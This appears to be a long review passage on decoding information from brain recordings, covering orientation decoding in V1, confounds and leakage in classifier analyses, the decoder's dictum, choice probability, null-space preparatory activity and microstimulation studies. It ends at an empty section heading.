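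A decoder can be accurate even when each voxel carries little information. Suppose that 52 per cent of a voxel's cells prefer vertical stripes and 48 per cent prefer horizontal ones, and that each cell fires at 30 spikes per second for its preferred stripes and 10 for the others. The average rate is then 20.4 spikes per second for vertical stripes and 19.6 for horizontal. If the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second, a decoder using this voxel alone identifies the stripes correctly on 54 per cent of trials. With 400 such voxels, independent noise and the right weights, it is correct on 98 per cent.

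Kamitani and Tong suggested that the small biases come from irregularities in the columns. In their simulations, perfectly regular columns gave poor decoding, and slightly irregular ones gave results like those from the real scans.

### Columns or a coarse map?

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, found a simpler source for the biases. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and voxels throughout the map responded slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A voxel that covers the area directly above the centre, for example, responds more to vertical lines. This preference varies smoothly over centimetres of cortex, so a scanner can detect it without any signal from columns.

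Freeman and colleagues tested whether the map is enough for decoding by grouping voxels by the part of the visual field they respond to and averaging each group. Decoding stayed well above chance with only a few groups, but fell to chance when they grouped voxels at random. They then removed from each voxel the part of its response that the map predicted. Accuracy in choosing among 16 tilts fell from 54 to 20 per cent. Removing a random component of the same kind lowered it only to 43 per cent. Chance is about 6 per cent, but the map's contribution can't be removed completely because the measured map is noisy, and 20 per cent was within the range they expected from that noise.

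Kamitani and Tong had made a similar check and reached the opposite conclusion. They equalised the average response in each of 16 sectors of the visual field, and the decoding error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees. Their correction may have been too weak. If the voxels in a sector share a preference but differ in its strength, equalising their average response leaves those differences for a decoder to use.

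Another test, smoothing the scans or keeping only their fine detail, does not show whether the decoded signal comes from columns. Decoding of tilt gets worse with smoothing and still works from the fine detail alone, as expected if the signal came from columns. But Freeman and colleagues found the same result when they decoded a stimulus's position in the visual field, which does not depend on columns. A large map on folded cortex also contains fine detail, because it has sharp reversals and irregular edges.

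Clifford, Mannion and colleagues (2011), in *Are coarse-scale orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?*, questioned whether decoding depends on such maps. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, used pairs of striped patterns tilted equally far to either side of vertical or horizontal, so that a general preference for vertical or horizontal would produce the same response to both. They concluded that decoding does not depend on global maps. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) reported that 2-millimetre voxels with opposite preferences lie intermingled within a small patch of V1, an arrangement a smooth map cannot produce, and that orientation can be decoded from either set alone.

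The coarse map could also have come partly from the edges of the striped patterns, because the response near an edge depends on how the stripes meet it. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, corrected for this effect using responses to natural scenes recorded in a high-field scanner, and still found a coarse map. Coarse and fine patterns therefore both seem to contribute to decoding, in proportions that probably depend on the stimuli and the voxel size. The fine patterns need not come from columns, since Kamitani and Tong noted that unevenly distributed blood vessels could also bias a voxel.

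### Information the scanner misses

If decoding depends on uneven mixtures of cells, it should fail when the cells are evenly mixed, however much information they carry. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared scans with single-cell recordings from the same face patches. The angle from which the monkey saw a face could be decoded from both. Cells in the anterior patches also strongly represented the face's identity, but it could not be decoded from the scans.

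*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) describes an earlier version of the analysis in more detail. The pictures showed four men from five angles, though according to Discover Magazine the published paper used five men. A linear decoder identified the man almost perfectly from 159 cells in AM, but performed at chance on scans of AM in both monkeys. The scans were unusually good, with 1-millimetre voxels and a contrast agent that roughly tripled the contrast relative to noise. For viewing angle, the decoder fitted to the scans even reproduced a mistake made by cells in the patch AL, between ML and AM, which confuse left and right profiles.

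Cells in the face patch AL encode both viewing angle and identity, but only viewing angle could be decoded from the scans. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same viewing angle, so some voxels respond more to profiles and others to frontal views. Cells that prefer different people are mixed together, so every voxel responds about equally to everyone. Poor signal at the front of the brain does not explain the failure to decode identity, because the signal from AM in one monkey was about as good as in patches of the other monkey from which viewing angle could be decoded.

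Most of the cells came from monkeys other than the two that were scanned, although 28 AM cells from one of the scanned monkeys also carried information about identity. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (2015) does report decoding identity from a face-selective region of the human brain, using two faces. But people and macaques may differ, and with only two faces, any consistent difference between them can support decoding. A failure to decode information from a scan is therefore weak evidence that the neurons lack it, and a success does not show that the rest of the brain uses it.

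### What distances leave out

Voxels cannot be matched one to one with neurons, and one person's voxels cannot be matched one to one with another's. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way round this called representational similarity analysis. The researcher records the response pattern for each stimulus, calculates how different each pair of patterns is, and enters the results in a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The researcher can then compare two brains, or a brain and a model, by comparing their tables. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte's team applied this to scans of people and single-cell recordings from monkeys viewing pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

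The method works across species because it ignores which cells or voxels produce the differences. If a change of stimulus moves the activity of two neurons from (0, 0) to either (5, 0) or (3, 4), the distance in the table is 5, so the table does not show whether one neuron changed or both did. A common choice of distance, 1 minus the correlation between patterns, leaves out more. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are perfectly correlated, so their distance is zero, and the table does not capture any variable that only scales up the whole pattern.

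Two tables can agree closely even when one of them lacks a variable altogether. Dubois found that the tables from cells and scans were clearly correlated. The correlation hardly changed when he shuffled the identity labels, but fell to chance when he shuffled the viewing-angle labels. Without this check, researchers might have taken the correlation as evidence that the scans captured the cells' whole code.

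The order of events in an experiment can make two brain patterns look more alike than they are. Responses in the scanner last for seconds, so when one event regularly follows another, the same noise affects the estimates of both patterns. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating patterns produces this spurious similarity, and they proposed a Bayesian method that reduces it. Comparing patterns only across separate scanning runs also helps, because the noise is mostly independent between runs.

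### Confounds that survive in accuracy

When an experiment compares two tasks, some participants often find task A harder and others task B. Suppose half find A harder, and a voxel responds only to difficulty, averaging 11 for a person's harder task and 9 for the easier one, with noise of standard deviation 2. The average difference between A and B across the group is then zero. But a decoder fitted to each person separately can use a difference in either direction, so it reaches 69 per cent accuracy in everyone. The group's average accuracy is also 69 per cent, because opposite differences don't cancel when accuracies are averaged.

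Michael Todd, Leigh Nystrom and Jonathan Cohen described this problem in 2013. In their experiment, apparent information about task rules in frontal cortex disappeared once they controlled for response time. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* notes that other researchers found no such effect of response time on task decoding, but as a precaution it adds response times to the model of the scans and checks whether decoding accuracy falls.

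Lukas Snoek and colleagues showed in 2019 that correcting for a confound can bias decoding accuracy. Discarding trials until the confound is balanced between the conditions tends to remove the trials that are hardest to classify, which raises accuracy. Estimating the confound's effect from the whole data set and subtracting it can push accuracy below chance.

Subtracting a confound's effect from all the trials before decoding can push accuracy below chance. Suppose a voxel contains only noise, there are two trials each of A and B, and the confound coincides exactly with the task. Subtracting the confound's effect makes the two A trials average zero, and the two B trials too. The A trials might end up at +1 and −1, and the B trials at −1 and +1. A decoder trained on the first trial of each learns that A is higher than B, and gets both remaining trials wrong, because the correction made each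 held-out trial the opposite of the training trial from the same condition.

To correct for a confound, researchers can estimate its effect from the training trials alone and subtract that estimate from the held-out trials. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* uses this method for eight nuisance variables, including brightness, colour and contrast. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* compares correction inside and outside cross-validation when predicting traits such as fluid intelligence from scans. Neither approach can separate a confound from the decoded variable if the two always change together, and a linear correction can miss a curved relationship.

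*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* shows a useful way to check whether a correction for confounds has worked. Besides predicting drinking from brain structure, it tests whether the scans predict participants' sex and recruitment site, and whether sex and site alone predict drinking. Both tests matter because a confound can mislead the decoder only if it is related to both the scans and the label.

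Face pictures provide a simpler example of a confound. One of the four men in Dubois's set was older, and his pictures were clearly brighter than the others. In one monkey, a decoder identified him well from scans of ML/MF and AL. Dubois attributes this to such basic visual differences.

### Leakage between training and testing

Held-out trials are a fair test only if they have not influenced the decoder. A frequent mistake is to choose voxels using all the data. Suppose there are 50,000 voxels of pure noise, with 10 trials of each of two conditions, and a researcher keeps the 50 voxels that differ most between the conditions. In a typical chosen voxel, the two averages will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations by chance. The held-out trials helped to create that difference, so a decoder using all 50 voxels will classify those trials almost perfectly. The researcher should choose voxels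 using only the training trials, or using separate scans, as Dubois did to locate the face patches.

Slow changes in the signal can also leak information from training trials to test trials, because trials close together in time resemble one another. *Neural representations of the content and production of human vocalization* describes an example in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Suppose a circle means "speak" and a square means "sing" in one block of trials, and the meanings swap in the next block. The meaning is then an exclusive-or of cue and block, so a linear decoder cannot read it if the recordings reflect only the cue's shape and a drift that is the same for both cues. But if the responses to the circle and the square drift by different amounts, the four average patterns, one for each cue in each block, no longer lie in one plane, and a linear decoder can separate the two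 meanings. It will also succeed on held-out trials from the same blocks, even without any brain signal for meaning. The researchers therefore trained the decoder on one session and tested it on another, where the drift would be different.

### Finding the real chance level

Even a sound analysis can reach high accuracy by luck when there are few trials. Someone who guesses on 20 two-choice trials will get at least 14 (70 per cent) right about 6 per cent of the time. A researcher who tests 20 regions with 20 trials each should therefore expect about one to reach 70 per cent by luck. Cross-validation reuses the same trials in different splits, so this calculation, which assumes independent guesses, does not apply exactly.

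The usual solution is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis thousands of times, which shows what accuracy to expect when there is nothing to decode. *Decoding the future from past experience* did this 10,000 times for each analysis of V1 in people who had learned to predict what they would see. After training, 10 of the 12 participants had a real accuracy above the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled results, compared with 2 of 12 before. The shuffling has to keep the other regularities of the data. Freeman and colleagues randomised the timing of each run in a way that preserved the similarity between neighbouring moments, which an ordinary shuffle would have destroyed.

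A decoder can perform above chance even when the average patterns are the same. Suppose a voxel averages zero in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 1 in condition A and 3 in condition B. A decoder that answers "B" whenever the reading exceeds 1.6, and "A" otherwise, is right 62 per cent of the time, because large readings come mostly from B. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* controls for this by subtracting each condition's average pattern and testing whether the classifier still works on what remains.

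### Weights are not a map of the signal

Once a decoder works, it is tempting to colour the brain by its weights. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 why this can mislead, using a case with two channels, which may be voxels or any other sensors. Let s be the signal of interest and d a disturbance that affects both channels:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s, with no noise left. Channel 2 contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's because subtracting it cancels the disturbance.

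A decoder can also give zero weight to a channel that carries the signal. If x₁ = s and x₂ = s + d, where s is the signal and d is unrelated activity, the best weights for recovering s are (1, 0).

Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern that the signal produces. In the first case, if s and d are independent with variances 1 and 4, then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The product is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. In the second case, the same calculation gives (1, 1). Each entry is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output.

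Kamitani and Tong coloured each voxel by the tilt for which it received the largest weight and called the result a map of orientation preference. The map shows which input would drive the detectors best, but a voxel's colour may partly reflect noise that the voxel helps to cancel. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025) corrects for this before testing whether the same voxels help to distinguish rules about sights and rules about sounds. The correction cannot remove a confound. If a decoder relies on response time, the corrected weights will accurately show the pattern for response time.

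### Models that return what the researcher assumed

Some researchers wanted more than a label from the scans and tried to reconstruct the tuning of the neurons themselves. An inverted encoding model begins with a set of imaginary channels, each with a bell-shaped preference for one tilt, and treats every voxel as a weighted sum of them. In matrix form, B = WC, where B holds the voxel readings, C the responses that the channels should give to the stimuli, and W the weights. The researcher estimates W from training trials and then inverts the model to obtain the channel responses for a new pattern b:

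ĉ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀb.

Decoding usually produces a smooth curve that peaks at the tilt the person saw. A narrower curve, for instance when people pay attention, does not necessarily mean that neurons have become more sharply tuned.

Justin Gardner and Taosheng Liu objected in 2019 that the shape of the curve reconstructed by an inverted model comes from the channels the researcher chose. If the researcher replaces the channels C with mixtures C′ = AC, where A is any invertible matrix, the estimated weights change from W to WA⁻¹. The model's predictions stay the same, because WA⁻¹AC = WC, but the inverted model now returns Aĉ instead of ĉ. For example, if there are eight channels and each new one is the old one plus half of the channel at right angles to it, the same scans produce a curve with two peaks, one at the tilt the person saw and a lower one 90 degrees away. Researchers can't use voxel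 measurements to choose between the two curves, because both models fit every voxel equally well. They can still use the curve to locate the stimulus, but they can't infer the neurons' tuning from its shape.

Newer methods reconstruct whole pictures and sounds. Kamitani Lab describes a two-stage system in which a translator converts brain activity into the internal features of an artificial network, and a generator turns those features into an image or a sound. A generator that produces realistic images can add details that weren't in the scan, much as the language model in a speech interface can supply a plausible word. Researchers can estimate how much of a picture comes from the brain by feeding the generator features decoded from shuffled scans, or by testing whether the picture still matches what the person saw when the stimuli are unlike any in the training set.

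## Does the brain use what a decoder can read?

A decoder can pass every check for leakage, confounds and chance accuracy and still rely on activity that has no effect on the rest of the brain. The experimenter knows what the person saw on each training trial and chooses the weights that best recover it. The cells that receive an area's output work without this information, and their synapses may combine the same activity differently or not receive it at all.

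### Who receives the signal?

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, Lee de-Wit and colleagues start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message needs a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. They illustrate the receiver's role with two thermostats. In one, the heater stays on as long as current flows through a wire. In the other, each pulse of current toggles the heater on or off. Someone who measured only the wire could not work out what a pulse does. De-Wit and colleagues argue that most brain imaging has the same problem, because experimenters treat themselves as the receiver and do not examine how the activity affects other parts of the cortex.

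V1's map of the visual field is one example of information that an experimenter can read but the brain may not use. Neighbouring points on the retina drive neighbouring cells in V1, so an experimenter can tell where an object is by seeing which patch of cortex is active. But a cell in another area has no obvious way to register that two of its inputs lie side by side. Some patients have readable maps but poor spatial vision. Researchers reconstructed the map in the V1 of DF, a woman with brain damage who has great difficulty judging where objects are relative to one another. Another patient, AG, has a map that looks normal but a large blind region on behavioural tests.

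The same concern applies to decoding tilt from V1. Decoders of brain scans often combine voxels from all of V1, but a single V2 cell receives input from only a small region of V1, so it could not compute that sum.

Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, raises a similar objection to the debate over whether neurons signal with firing rates or spike timing. He argues that researchers should ask which quantity has a causal role in neural activity, but have instead asked which one an outside observer can see varying with the stimulus. In 2019 he extended the criticism to neural coding in general. The objection also applies to most of the decoders described so far, because they count spikes. A spike count could predict the stimulus accurately while the receiving cells respond to something else, such as which spikes arrive together.

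### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if an experimenter can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because it carries that information.

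The best defence of the dictum depends on the decoder being linear, because one neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, as DiCarlo and Cox argued. Misaki and colleagues therefore call linearly decodable information "explicit", because a single cell that received the whole pattern could extract it in one step. Kriegeskorte and Kievit define explicit representation the same way.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that neurons can compute weighted sums, but they argue that the fitted weights may have nothing to do with the ones the brain uses, because a linear decoder will use any difference between conditions that it can find. In one of their examples, the visual area MT is more specialised for motion than V1, since most MT cells respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of V1 cells. Yet one scanning study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only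 65 per cent from MT and its neighbours. The reason appears to be a bias in V1's responses to direction that is absent in MT.

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding cannot show that the brain uses the information, or even that it could. The second claim is convincing for scans, since no neuron receives a voxel's blood-oxygen signal as input, but it seems too strong for recordings from single cells. If 100 recorded neurons support a linear readout, a cell with suitable connections to them could perform it. Whether such a cell exists depends on the anatomy, and one cell may not have enough synapses. Majaj and colleagues estimated that a readout would need about 60,000 IT neurons to match human performance, but a cortical neuron typically has about 10,000 synapses, so a readout of that size would have to be spread over many cells and take more than one step.

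Both sides therefore need evidence beyond decoding accuracy. De-Wit and colleagues want to know which aspect of activity in one area predicts activity in an area that receives its output. They suggest testing, for example, whether the output of a linear classifier applied to V1 activity predicts later activity in MT better than V1's overall level of activity does. Ritchie and colleagues would accept a plausible psychological model that predicts people's behaviour from the arrangement of activity patterns. Advocates of linear readout, such as Majaj and colleagues, have looked for a match between decoders and behaviour across many tasks. Brette wants evidence that the activity has a causal role. Establishing that ultimately requires changing the activity, though several tests can narrow the possibilities without doing so.

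### Does the signal fail when the animal does?

If the brain relies on a signal, mistakes should be more common when the signal is weak or wrong. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people as they sorted shapes into three categories. A decoder could identify the category from patterns in several brain areas. In the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds strongly to objects, it could do so when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Early visual areas did not show this difference between correct and incorrect trials. Williams and colleagues concluded that only some decodable patterns contribute to performance.

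De-Wit and colleagues describe the result differently, saying that the decoder for LOC often made the same mistake as the person. This would be stronger evidence than a missing signal. A signal might disappear on error trials because inattention weakened patterns all over the brain, including ones that have no effect on the answer. Such general weakening would not explain an LOC pattern that resembled the category the person wrongly chose.

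The result for early visual areas is also ambiguous. Shape information must pass through these areas to reach LOC, so the brain depends on some form of it there. If errors arise at a later stage, the early signal will look the same on correct and incorrect trials even though the brain uses it. The test can therefore identify areas whose signals vary with performance, but it cannot show that the brain ignores the other signals.

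The part of LOC that tracks behaviour also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* compared activity patterns with people's judgments of how similar shapes looked. The patterns matched these judgments in pFs, the forward part of LOC, but not in LO, the rear part. Williams and colleagues had found the reverse for correct categorisation. The results may differ because their categories were easy to tell apart, while the shapes in the similarity study differed only slightly.

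### Choices about an unchanging stimulus

Wrong answers often occur with difficult stimuli. To separate the two, an experimenter can repeat one ambiguous stimulus, such as a field of dots moving at random, and ask the monkey each time whether the dots moved left or right. The stimulus favours neither answer, so any relation between a cell's firing and the answers must come from something other than the stimulus.

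Choice probability measures how a cell's firing relates to the animal's choice. It is the probability that the cell fired more on a randomly chosen trial that ended in "right" than on one that ended in "left", with ties counting as half. Suppose a cell fired at 20, 22 and 24 spikes per second on three "right" trials and at 18, 20 and 22 on three "left" trials. Of the nine pairs, the "right" trial has the higher rate in six and ties in two, so the choice probability is 7/9, or 0.78. A cell whose firing was unrelated to the choice would have a value of 0.5. In the experiments on MT that made the measure standard in the 1990s, the average was only about 0.55.

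A value above 0.5 does not show that the cell influences the decision. Ralf Haefner and colleagues worked out in 2013 what a linear readout implies. If the noise is bell-shaped, the choices are balanced, and the animal answers "right" whenever a weighted sum D of the cells' activity exceeds a cut-off, then

choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2),

where ρ is the correlation between the cell's firing and D across trials with the same stimulus. The cell's weight in D affects the result only through ρ.

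Two invented cases show how choice probability can mislead. In the first, D is the firing rate of cell B alone, and cell A has no connection to the decision, but its noise has a correlation of 0.2 with B's. Cell A's choice probability is then 0.59, higher than the MT average. In the second, D = r₁ − r₂, and the noise in the two cells has variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1. The covariance between r₁ and D is 1 − 1 = 0, so cell 1 has a choice probability of exactly 0.5, even though the decision depends on it directly. Like a map of decoding weights corrected for noise, choice probability shows which cells vary with the output, and these need not be the cells that produce it.

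The decision can also influence the sensory cells, through connections that run back from later areas. Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming tested this in 2009 with recordings from V2. If noise in sensory cells causes the choices, the cells' activity should be most closely related to the choice when the stimulus influences the choice most. They found that the strength of this relation and the influence of the stimulus changed in opposite directions during a trial, and concluded that signals from later areas contribute to choice-related activity.

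Ritchie and colleagues describe similar cases in scans of V1. Activity there predicted whether people saw a visual illusion, and the effect of people's expectations on V1 predicted how well they performed. But V1 mainly encodes simple properties such as tilt and brightness, so they doubt that a link with behaviour shows that V1 represents anything more complex.

### Comparing rival decoders with behaviour

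An experimenter can also apply several decoders to the same recordings and see which best predicts an animal's or person's behaviour. For example, the comparison of IT and V4 by Majaj and colleagues makes a readout based on V4 alone unlikely. But this method can only rank the decoders that the experimenter tested, and two decoders with different weights can make nearly identical predictions.

Reaction times give a finer measure than accuracy. In signal detection theory, an observer compares the evidence on each trial with a boundary, and one extension predicts faster responses when the evidence is further from it. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues treated a linear decoder's boundary as the observer's. In both brain scans and recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, they found that people categorised an object faster when the brain activity it evoked lay further from the boundary.

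Ritchie and colleagues think studies that relate a decoder's score to response time are a step in the right direction, though they do not claim that such studies settle what the activity represents. The score predicts how long a person will take to respond, which is information that the labels used to fit the decoder do not contain. However, a clear picture of a typical animal might produce a distinct pattern in many brain areas and also allow a fast response, so an area that plays no part in the response could show the same correlation.

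### Preparing to move without moving

Researchers studying motor cortex can record muscle activity as well as neural activity. In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed an explanation for why the preparatory activity that the population vector picks up does not move the arm. If a muscle receives a weighted sum of neural activity, some changes in that activity cancel out in the sum. The directions of these changes form the null space of the muscle's readout, and the directions that do affect the muscle are called output-potent.

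Suppose two neurons drive a shoulder muscle needed for reaches to either side, and the drive to the muscle is r₁ + r₂ − 40.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Drive to muscle | Decoder, r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach left | 28 | 12 | 0 | +16 |
| Preparing to reach right | 12 | 28 | 0 | −16 |
| Reaching left | 35 | 25 | +20 | +10 |
| Reaching right | 25 | 35 | +20 | −10 |

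During preparation, one neuron's rate rises by as much as the other's falls, so the muscle receives no drive. The decoder can still read the plan perfectly because its weights, (1, −1), point along the null space. When the monkey reaches left, the rates change from rest by (15, 5), which is 10 times (1, 1) plus 5 times (1, −1), and only the (1, 1) part affects the muscle.

The older explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to make the muscles contract. In the example, the rates before a leftward reach might then be 23 and 21. The drive would be 4, and the monkey would stay still if the muscle needed more than 4 to contract.

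Kaufman and colleagues recorded from M1 and the dorsal premotor cortex while monkeys waited to reach. Neural activity changed during the wait, but the changes cancelled out in the weighted sums that matched muscle activity. Similarly, much of the premotor cortex's preparatory activity fell in directions that had little effect on M1.

Since a few muscles read out many neurons, most directions in population space are null, and some preparatory activity would fall there by chance. If activity spans six dimensions and the muscles respond to three, randomly oriented activity would have half of its variance in the null space. Evidence for the hypothesis must therefore show a larger share of preparatory activity in the null space than chance would give. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends the analysis to other brain regions in mice trained to lick. It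 finds the movement dimensions by matching each region's activity to that of the brain nuclei that drive licking, and treats the orthogonal dimensions as null.

*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary on Kaufman and colleagues' work, called the hypothesis potentially paradigm-shifting but argued that it seems to contradict earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) found evidence against it in a different system, a part of the frontal eye fields that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the coming movement, which should not happen if the preparatory activity were confined to a null space.

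Darlington and Lisberger propose that this area's output sets the gain, or how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. If eye speed is roughly the gain times the target's speed, raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 has no effect while the target is still. Once the target moves at 10 degrees per second, the eyes follow at 9 degrees per second instead of 5. On this account, preparation can affect the readout without causing movement. Different motor areas may prevent early movement in different ways, so the null-space result for reaching may not apply elsewhere.

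A null space is relative to a particular readout, so activity that cancels out at the muscles may still affect other brain areas that receive signals from motor cortex. Hennig et al. call different activity patterns redundant when they produce the same activity downstream. They note that this redundancy may be useful as well as unavoidable, since it could let an animal prepare a movement without making it.

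### Which patterns in V1 reach V2?

Most areas of cortex don't control muscles directly, but researchers can record from two connected areas at once. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, did this with V1 and V2 in anaesthetised macaques. Both areas respond to the stimulus, so a simple correlation between them would show little about how they communicate. According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), the researchers instead used trial-to-trial fluctuations in activity. They examined how well fluctuations in one group of V1 neurons predicted those in V2 and those in a second group of V1 neurons.

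Their method, reduced-rank regression, limits how many patterns of V1 activity the prediction can use. Ordinary regression predicts each target neuron's activity y from a separate weighted sum of the source activity x. Suppose three V1 neurons predict two V2 neurons as follows:

y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂, y₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Both equations use only the sum x₁ + x₂, so one dimension of V1 activity predicts both V2 neurons. If neuron 1 rises by 5 and neuron 2 falls by 5, neither V2 neuron changes. Neuron 3 has no effect. With real data, the researcher adds dimensions one at a time until adding more no longer improves predictions on held-out trials. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes this method as the most popular way to estimate a communication subspace, the set of dimensions through which one area influences another.

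Semedo and colleagues found that V2's fluctuations were related to only a small subset of V1 activity patterns, which were not the ones in which V1 varied most. Predicting the activity of other V1 neurons took more dimensions than predicting V2's. An experimenter who decoded a variable from the patterns in which V1 varied most might therefore be reading activity that has little influence on V2.

That conclusion needs caution for several reasons. V1 also projects to other areas, including MT, and patterns that do not affect V2 might affect those. The method finds only linear relations, and fluctuations shared by V1 and V2 could come from a third area that drives both. The number of dimensions depends partly on the number of neurons recorded. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces the main result in a model circuit, with fewer dimensions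 between V1 and V2 than within V1. This suggests that the difference does not require a special mechanism for selecting signals.

The communication subspace also depends on which way the signals travel. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) report in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* that signals going up the visual pathway involve different patterns of population activity from those coming back down.

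The influence of one area on another can also change quickly. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area influenced the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a hundred milliseconds. The higher area's influence on V1 changed faster when the stimulus predicted a reward. A single set of weights fitted to whole trials would average over these changes, so it could miss patterns that reach the next area only briefly.

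## What happens when neurons are stimulated along a decoded direction?

An experimenter can test whether an animal relies on a decodable signal by changing the neural activity and observing its behavior. Suppose the animal's choice depends on a weighted sum, D = v·r + c, where r is the population activity, v holds the weights the brain uses, and c is a constant. Stimulation that changes the activity by δ changes D by v·δ. The experimenter doesn't know v but can roughly choose δ and see which way the animal's choices shift.

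The decoder's weights are a poor guide to which δ to choose. In the earlier example where both channels carried the signal, the best decoding weights were (1, 0), but the signal shifted activity along the coding direction (1, 1). If the brain reads only channel 2, so that v = (0, 1), a push along the decoder's weights has no effect on D, but a push along the coding direction raises it. More generally, when the variable changes, activity shifts by some amount a and D changes by v·a, so a push equal to a changes D by the same amount for any linear readout v. If such a push leaves the behaviour unchanged, the animal probably doesn't read the variable from those neurons. This reasoning assumes that the experimenter can produce exactly the intended push, which few tools allow.

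### What the tools can target

| Tool | Effect | What the experimenter controls | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microstimulation | Current from an electrode excites nearby cells | Place and moment | Also excites axons that pass the electrode on their way elsewhere |
| Muscimol or cooling | Silences a region, often a few millimetres across | Place | Works slowly, and muscimol lasts for hours |
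| Chemogenetics | A drug silences cells that carry an added receptor | Place and cell type | Works slowly |
| Optogenetics | Light excites or silences cells that carry an added light-sensitive protein | Place, cell type and moment | All the sensitive cells in the beam respond together |
| Two-photon holographic stimulation | Focused light excites individually chosen cells | Single cells and moment | Usually reaches only tens of cells |

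Combining holographic stimulation with imaging lets an experimenter record what each cell responds to and then choose which ones to excite. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* notes that mice can detect stimulation even when it activates only a few cells.

### Shifting judgements with an electrode

Microstimulation works best where neighbouring cells have similar tuning, as in visual area MT, where cells that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, used this layout to test whether MT activity affects what a monkey reports seeing. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. If the cells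 near the electrode preferred upward motion, the dots moving together went up or down, and the researchers stimulated those cells on some trials.

Stimulation made the monkeys choose the cells' preferred direction more often. The shift was statistically significant at about half of the sites, and nearly always in the predicted direction. Its size can be expressed as the fraction of dots that would have to move in the preferred direction to produce the same shift. For example, if a monkey reports upward motion on 50 per cent of trials when all the dots move at random, and on 75 per cent when a tenth of them move up, then stimulation that produces 75 per cent during random motion has the same effect as moving a tenth of the dots up.

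A constant push adds the same v·δ to D at every motion strength, so it should shift the curve of choices against motion strength sideways without flattening it. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* found this pattern in IT. In 53 sessions where monkeys judged how glossy an object looked, nearly all the significant changes were sideways shifts.

Other findings also supported a role for MT. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) reported that chemical lesions of MT impaired performance on the task, and that single MT cells were sensitive enough to account for how well the monkeys did. In 2002, Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction around a circle. During stimulation, the monkeys' answers tended to fall between the direction of the dots and the stimulated cells' preferred direction, as a population vector would predict, unless the two directions were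 nearly opposite.

Face-selective cells also cluster, and in 2006 Afraz, Kiani and Esteky stimulated them while monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed faces. Stimulating face-selective sites biased the answers towards "face", while stimulating other sites in IT did not. The bias was larger at more selective sites and in larger clusters. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* instead used muscimol to silence the face patch ML in one hemisphere. This made monkeys worse at finding faces, even though they could look around freely and had 11 other face patches.

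Moeller and colleagues (2017) asked monkeys whether two pictures shown in succession were the same. When they stimulated a face patch, the monkeys often reported that two identical faces were different. Stimulation did not affect judgments of many other objects, but it did affect judgments of some with face-like shapes, such as apples, and even of some objects that did not activate the patch at all. An effect of stimulation therefore does not prove that the patch's natural activity contributes to how a monkey sees an object.

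### A decision signal the monkeys could do without

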